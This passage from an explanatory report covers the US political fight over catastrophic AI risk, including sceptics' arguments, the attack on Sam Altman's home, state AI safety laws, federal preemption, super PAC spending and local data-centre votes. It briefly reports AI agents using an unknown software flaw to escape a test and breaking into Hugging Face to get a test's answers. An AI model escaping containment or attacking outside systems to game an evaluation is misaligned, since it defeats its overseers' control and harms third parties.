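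Other replies attack the motives of the people who warn. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former officials of the Biden administration. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Basu reports, Sacks and his fellow podcasters suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) timed for the election season. The investor Brad Gerstner complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought were "hiding behind a political agenda", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Trump's favourite word, "hoax", is an accusation as well as mockery, because a hoax is a deliberate deception.

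Appeals to competition with China change the subject from whether AI is dangerous to who will have it. When reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that he was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. Four days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump, "Those predictions are inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race" (quoted in PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers*, 2026). Huang's objection concerns the effect of believing the predictions and leaves open whether they are true. A more serious version of the argument is that if the United States slows down alone, the same danger will arrive anyway under a government that Americans trust less.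 But winning the race does not protect against losing control of AI, and a country with a year's lead could use some of that time for testing.

Some critics on the left think the warnings distract from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on 14 September, objected that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while executives get rich. (Experiments have found no consistent evidence that extinction headlines distract individual readers in this way.)

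Finally, some people give technical reasons for thinking the danger is remote or controllable. The best known is probably Yann LeCun, who in March 2024 called the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable.

These examples show that each kind of reply exists, but not how common it is. Reporters select the most quotable remarks, so a president who says "hoax" gets more attention than many engineers who say they aren't sure. Nobody has drawn a random sample of what politicians, investors and academics have said about catastrophic AI risk.

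### Two catalogues of scepticism

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes the risk is real, began collecting objections to it long before ChatGPT. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists dozens of insults from earlier writing, among them "AI weenies", "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse". It also sorts the arguments into six groups: objections about priorities, technical matters, safety research and ethics, those he considers biased, and the rest. The technical group is the largest, with 13 objections, including that people can always switch a machine off and that a program without a body cannot hurt anyone.

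The list is a useful historical record, partly because some of the objections have held up better than others. The claim that AI cannot come up with novel plans is hard to maintain now that agents have used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a test. The objection that other problems matter more is no stronger or weaker than it was in 2021.

Yampolskiy's judgements of the sceptics are less reliable than his list. He takes his vocabulary from disputes about climate change and defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. But the consensus he has in mind exists mainly among people who work on AI safety, and he describes many other AI researchers as "wrong experts", arguing that building AI is different from making it safe. This is close to circular, because people who think a danger trivial seldom make a career of studying it, so specialists in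 almost any danger will tend to agree that it is serious. He does say that "scepticism" is the better word for doubts about superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) instead distinguish denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept that there is some risk but doubt its extent. This is helpful, but the survey then sorts both groups' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the arguments are wrong. It also describes denialists as people who believe that the benefits of AI far outweigh the risks, but someone could believe that after looking carefully at the evidence, or because they put a high value on curing diseases.

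The computer scientist Michael Littman made one of the arguments that the 2023 survey rejects. In 2015 he compared designing safeguards for a superhuman AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Dario Amodei made a very similar argument in 2026, when he explained why a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. Amodei wants to slow AI down, and if the argument is respectable coming from him, it was not a symptom of denial when Littman made it.

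### The technical case and the best reply to it

LeCun made his case in 2024 on a podcast hosted by the computer scientist Lex Fridman. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks his argument down into its premises. He argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so engineers can correct each generation of systems before they build the next. He also argued that defences will improve along with attacks. For example, an AI that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as clever and will work like spam filters. He added that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage for long. Other optimists on the podcast argued that because AI is designed, whereas animals evolved, it will lack the drives that would make it want to harm anyone.

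The history of technology gives this some support. PJ Media, a conservative site, recalls that nearly 4,000 people died in accidents on the Mississippi river system between 1810 and 1840, largely because steamboats caught fire or their boilers exploded. Congress passed a safety law in 1852, which helped. But people learned slowly, and many died in the meantime. The worst explosion killed 1,800 people in 1865, thirteen years after the law.

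Yampolskiy appeared on the same podcast three months after LeCun and gave probably the best reply to him. With an existential risk "there is no second chance", as Koçak and colleagues paraphrase him, so the usual cycle of failure and repair does not apply. Because all of LeCun's historical examples are dangers that humanity survived, they cannot show that countermeasures would arrive in time to prevent extinction. Yampolskiy also compared permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug while modifying itself.

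This last step proves less than it seems to, because the danger depends on how often a system would fail. No engineer can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash, but people fly anyway because crashes are rare. If the chance of a fatal failure is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it is 63 per cent. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on this arithmetic and still have no way to measure the yearly rate.

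The point about design is also weaker than it looks. Nick Bostrom argues that most goals make it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so an AI could seek power without anyone building in a drive for it. The July break-in fits this argument, since by OpenAI's account the agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to their test. LeCun can reply that this was bad containment, and that engineers now know what to fix.

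Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, wrote that doomsday scenarios involve a long series of ifs and don't happen if any one of them fails. His argument doesn't depend on any view about engineering. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Yampolskiy answers that there are countless routes to a dangerous AI, including someone building one on purpose. With ten independent routes at those odds, the chance that at least one leads to disaster would be about 27 per cent. The routes aren't independent, though, because nearly all of them fail if superintelligence is impossible, so on these made-up numbers the combined chance would be between 3 and 27 per cent.

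### Where the arguments part ways

Koçak and colleagues wanted to know what kind of disagreement this is. Their study, which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026, covers 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the speakers' premises for them. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation, and added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had left unstated. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the final decision. Two people then checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

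There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The study paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, compared with 37 per cent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 per cent for its effect on human relationships. The study then used the models to look for "root" disagreements within those pairs, those that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

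| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of what people said, and definitions make up the rest. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues summarise the whole debate as being about whether AI is an artefact that its makers can foresee and control or a process that they can't.

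This is good evidence against the theories that sceptics don't care whether people die and that pessimists haven't thought it through. The pessimists gave slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for the optimists. But one man chose all the guests and gave them hours to explain themselves in a friendly setting. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how common ridicule is, and its speakers may be more reasonable than most. They also left over 40 per cent of their evaluations unstated, so the models had to reconstruct many of the values that the study then found to matter little. Two of the three models come from companies that are parties to the dispute.

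Values seem to play a larger part in the dispute between people who fear extinction and people who study present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of it to the same disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. They add that the first group tends to count everyone equally, including future generations, while the second gives priority to people who are already badly off. Better forecasts would not resolve this difference in priorities.

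### Whether the warnings serve the people who give them

Questioning the motives behind warnings can be reasonable, because AI companies can benefit from them. Saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, which may appeal to customers. Costly safety rules may also suit large companies, which can afford lawyers, better than the start-ups that compete with them. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult", but the same essay contained a better argument, which economists call "bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to Prohibition, which Baptists sincerely supported and which made bootleggers rich. On this view it doesn't matter whether Amodei believes what he says, because sincere people may campaign for rules that mostly help incumbents.

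Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all stories of such a plot "clearly false". He points out that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Company heads also held these views before they had companies. Amodei was already debating the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in 2017 he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers.

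This should persuade most people that the warnings are not a fraud. It is much less effective against Andreessen's charge about bootleggers, because he already grants that some of the campaigners are sincere. Alexander also repeats a New Yorker story about mixed motives within a single company. When an adviser proposed in 2017 that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

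Judging the proposed rule seems more useful than judging the person proposing it. A licence that only rich companies could afford would protect them from competitors. A speed limit on developing the most advanced systems would slow the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, so greed alone would probably not explain a leader's support for it.

People who offer reassurance about AI can be suspected of self-interest too. Yampolskiy compares AI developers to tobacco companies and says that people whose salary and stock options depend on a technology will find it hard to accept that it is unsafe. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and Huang's company, Nvidia, earns its money from chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. If a financial interest is enough to discredit Amodei's fears, it also discredits LeCun's and Huang's confidence, so the argument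 has to be settled on its merits.

Johnston (2026) reverses the accusation of a "psyop", arguing in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups, some with money at stake, were promoting the online attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston isn't neutral either, since he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for more oversight of AI companies. He does concede that many well-funded groups are trying to draw public attention to AI risk, and that they deserve scrutiny.

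### From the pause letter to the "hoax"

In 2023 some of the angriest replies came from other researchers who wanted to restrain AI companies. Bristow and colleagues describe how people who studied bias and discrimination criticised that year's pause letter for favouring speculative risks over present harms. One complaint was that the elites who worry about extinction are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Some critics traced the concern about extinction to eugenics. People worried about extinction, in turn, dismissed bias as a "pet issue", and some thought that working only on bias was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Yet both groups distrusted the companies and supported many of the same policies.

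Governments were more receptive to the warnings in 2023 than in 2025. In February 2025 France hosted a successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit in Paris, under the name AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also suggested asking whether the safety rules that large companies wanted would benefit the public or the companies themselves. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Amodei called the event a missed opportunity. Vance mostly declined to discuss the warnings rather than calling them false, which made his position harder to rebut.

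The administration's language became more combative over the following months. In July 2025 it published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", and in October Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By September 2026 Trump was calling fear of AI a hoax, along with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

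Trump has wanted to accelerate AI throughout his time in office. Basu thinks he has wanted this from the start, but as a candidate in February 2024 he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", although he was talking mainly about faked videos. Even in his "hoax" speech, he said that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN. Not all conservatives agreed with him. PJ Media called the word "hoax" unhelpful and thought the stakes were too high for political games.

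Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts can turn into conflicts of identity, which evidence is much less likely to resolve. Trump invites such a conflict with his list of hoaxes, which encourages his supporters to judge a claim about software by which side makes it.

### Who changed position

While Trump was dismissing the warnings, some company heads were discussing a slowdown. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and that he hoped others would do the same, according to people who spoke to Mason on condition of anonymity. *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same week Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade "not unreasonable". Days later Amodei published his call to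 pace development, citing the break-in and AI's growing share of AI research. Altman's reasons are harder to establish because his remarks were private.

Altman and Amodei had changed their minds about the remedy more than about the danger. Altman had signed the 2023 extinction statement and Amodei had been worried for more than a decade, but their willingness to consider going slower was new. Among those who had dismissed the danger, Sacks and Huang showed no sign of changing their views, and LeCun blamed the incidents on poor engineering.

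Altman's position was far from Amodei's. On 4 October he told Politico that, unlike some of the stricter safety advocates, OpenAI believed "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He gave this as one reason for preferring lighter regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, took it as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed about regulation. Societies already accept some harm from useful technologies, such as deaths from car accidents. Whether the same principle applies to AI depends on which bad things he meant. Fraud and job losses can be weighed against the benefits, but if AI caused human extinction, there would be no one left to benefit.

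The pollster Adam Carlson said, roughly, that Altman had not specified what people were supposed to accept. Most of the other reactions in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) were abuse, including "narcissistic freaks" and "sociopaths". Hostility in this debate also comes from people who do not reject the warnings.

Statements by a company's head are also an unreliable guide to what the company will do. A leader who tells his staff that he is considering a slowdown may still decide against it. Likewise, Trump's officials might take precautions against a danger that he calls a hoax.

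### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about human extinction from AI. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document about killing Altman that also listed the names and addresses of other executives and investors. The suspect's lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis.

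He had weak links to peaceful campaigners. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him after he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack.

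Altman responded within hours, calling people's fear of AI "justified" and asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). Four days after the attack, Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Spider's Web's *OpenAI po ataku na Altmana* (2026) reports that Lehane also found it significant that PauseAI had deleted some of the suspect's messages. PauseAI said a moderator had begun deleting them as a routine part of banning the account, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

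Interpretations differ on whether Lehane was using the attack to discredit peaceful critics. His colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting that they should not voice their concerns. After reading the full interview, Wolfe softened his objection and said Lehane had acknowledged that people had legitimate reasons to question AI.

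The Dossier newsletter's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames the attack on Sam Altman's house on the ideas of named campaigners, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, while granting that leading figures had condemned the violence. Its author, a commentator, asks why anyone who truly expects extinction would stop at writing articles. One answer is that burning an executive's gate does not make AI any safer, because the company continues without him and the public turns against the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, makes this argument in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and adds that such violence would be immoral even if it worked. Dossier also describes a shooting near the house two days later as a second attack on Altman, but an OpenAI spokesperson said that it had no connection to him.

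Three days before the petrol bomb, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note against data centres. On the other side of the debate, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said that an investor had called for violence against him. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI, worried that further attacks would make a peaceful movement look dangerous. The sociologist Doug McAdam told CNN, however, that a violent fringe sometimes makes a movement's moderates seem more credible.

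## Lobbying, elections and laws

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill to create legal duties in response to warnings of AI catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and many of its supporters took the veto as proof that AI companies can stop laws they dislike. Since then companies have spent heavily both for and against regulation, winning some fights and losing others.

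### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per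 cent of the cost of the computing used in training.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and that the bill might drive companies out of California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared it would harm open models, because developers might be held responsible for what other people did with models they had released. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Anthropic initially asked for changes. In August Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's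 benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether people were using a system for risky or basic purposes.

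The objection about size looks weaker because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. He probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered. Shortly before the veto, he said he worried about a chilling effect on the industry, which was also the opponents' main complaint. California is home to most of the leading AI companies, so he might have had the same worry without hearing from opponents, and the overlap doesn't show that lobbying changed his mind.

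### What later state laws kept

Wiener also wrote SB 53. New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state assembly and Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
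| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require disclosure but lack the provisions in earlier versions that could have stopped a release. New York's legislators had passed a stronger RAISE Act, with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and fines of up to $30 million, but Hochul negotiated weaker terms before signing it. The penalties also shrank. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

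Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly made existing promises enforceable. This is riskification in Corry's sense, since California recognised the possibility of catastrophe and responded with routine reporting duties and fines. The law requires much less of the companies than SB 1047 would have, but more than was required before, so whether it counts as a victory for them depends on the point of comparison.

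### Federal attempts to override the states

Most large AI companies would prefer a single federal standard. Congress can create one by preemption, passing a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The first big attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November.

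Donald Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and denied certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already overrode some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these was a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

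The administration could still influence the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with public safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that in June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, so the fight evidently didn't ruin him with Republican voters. In Colorado, legislators replaced a 2024 law on AI with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. (Colorado's law was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not about catastrophe.)

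The debate in Congress has moved from whether to override state AI laws to how much to override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It applied only to developers training models above 10²⁶ operations, and would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

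After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline on 19 November that included "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

In early December 2026, no federal statute overrode state laws on advanced AI. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on its own assumptions about adoption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia and CCIA's president still disagreed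 about state powers on 1 December, although Fiefia thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wanted states to keep control over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety.

### Two networks of campaign money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light federal rules that override state rules. Public First (not the London polling firm of the same name) started months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit published the fullest account of how their candidates did.

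| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two races on the list still undecided at the time of the count. Many of them were running in safe seats, so it does not follow that opposing regulation was the more popular position, or that Leading the Future spent its money better. A network can win 85 per cent of its races without changing the result of any of them. To use invented odds, if 40 of the 48 candidates had a 97 per cent chance of winning without any help and the other eight had an even chance, they would be expected to win about 43 seats (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5), slightly more than they did.

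In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) examined the networks' Federal Election Commission filings and found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Both had been more willing to take sides in primaries, but win rates there were also misleading, because networks that disagree about policy can both have near-perfect records if they back favourites in different districts. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office reported that at one point in the summer 25 of Leading the Future's candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, while every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores.

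The national swing toward Democrats probably affected the general election far more than either super PAC network did. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost.

The results are even harder to treat as a verdict on AI because the networks' television and online advertisements largely avoided the subject, as Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Smaller groups did campaign on AI. The Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, spent more than $1 million each against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both candidates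 lost, but with so few cases and such a strong national swing, these results also prove little about voters' views on AI.

Donors may also care more about access to winners than about changing who wins. That would explain spending on safe seats, though the winners may still disagree with their donors. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" after his election. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

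### What the filings show about the money

Reported totals vary because reporters count different kinds of spending. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal filings, puts the network's spending at $37.3 million. This includes only independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that openly support or oppose a federal candidate. The figure is consistent with press reports of $27.4 million in the primaries and about $10 million in the general election. The network's main committee raised $75.1 million, its affiliates raised another $5.7 million, and it had just over $20 million left at the end. It therefore probably spent between $55 million and $60 million in total, close to the $54 million in the table above. The spending beyond independent expenditures may have gone to staff, polling and state races such as the one in Florida.

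The higher figures for the network's funds include money pledged but not yet received. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, while its main committee reported to the FEC that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million of this, but he withdrew from a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected.

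Public First's total is harder to check because it comes from the group itself. Its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, reported $18.5 million in independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). About three-quarters of the money the PAC raised came from Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has disclosed giving the non-profit $20 million, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donations for campaigning.

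Leading the Future has a similar non-profit, and its filings may conceal how money was spent as well as who donated it. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's committees routed payments through shell companies to hide their spending. The allegation comes from a watchdog group and is not a finding by the commission.

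People and companies in the technology industry therefore funded both sides of the argument. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. An employee of Meta's superintelligence laboratory gave $50,000 to Public First's Democratic arm, while Meta was funding super PACs of its own. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that more than $20 million had gone into state-level races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, says the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would suit its own business, and its rivals' spending is open to the same suspicion.

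### The race against Alex Bores

In June 2026 Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. By Sledge's count, the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against him, 42 per cent of their primary spending. That implies about $13.1 million in his favour, less than the $15 million that NDTV Profit and Stan attribute to Public First. Some counts may include money from two smaller committees that also supported Bores, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC.

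Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters in the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Outside groups spent more supporting Bores than opposing him, and he might have lost to Lasher even without the networks' involvement. His defeat could still be taken as a warning to any legislator who writes a law on AI safety, and Leading the Future's critics think the network intended it as one.

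The attack seems to have hurt the people behind it. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, prompted the protests inside OpenAI that preceded Brockman's withdrawal, and turned Leading the Future into an issue in other campaigns. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That November, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, two legislators known for state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. If the network meant to frighten legislators who write such laws out of politics, it failed with these two, though nobody can count any others who quietly decided not to write one.

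### The Senate race in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. Reports of the amount range from just over $2 million to more than $5 million. The lowest figure, from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, includes only spending by American Mission, the network's Republican arm. A second committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October, and Transformer reports that it spent its entire $2.51 million on Graham. Citation Needed puts the two committees' combined spending at $5.2 million, so about $2.7 million came from American Mission. The figures in between, $4.1 million in NDTV Profit and $4.8 million in Stan's report, are probably earlier counts, since committees report new spending until the end of a campaign.

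Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that industry support can hurt a candidate, but not how much. The network's money was also only part of what Republicans spent on the race. CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate* reported that a Republican super PAC contributed about as much. Republicans also lost that night in many places where nobody had mentioned data centres.

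### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states voted directly on data centres. The most quoted result is in the title of Stanciuc (2026), *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 measures decided over the whole year went against developers. The totals differ because some local results arrived late and organisations count different measures. All of these accounts report only one industry victory, and those that name the place identify it as Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

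The ballot measures on data centres ranged from temporary pauses to permanent bans. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

Across the measures, 77 per cent of voters rejected data centre development. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds that citizens, not officials, initiated more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organised. That figure therefore doesn't represent the whole country, although national polls also find large majorities against having a data centre nearby. A campaign group told Mother Jones that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is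 even roughly right, spending had very little effect on these votes.

People opposed data centres mostly for local reasons. An organiser in northern Florida said people he met while canvassing nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Memphis, Black-led groups had fought Musk's xAI over air pollution and the lack of public oversight, and they saw the dispute as part of a longer struggle over who has to live beside industry. In Ohio, Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found that worries about electricity bills and the power grid were equally common in cities, suburbs and farming areas. These concerns are consistent with the reasons opponents gave in the August survey.

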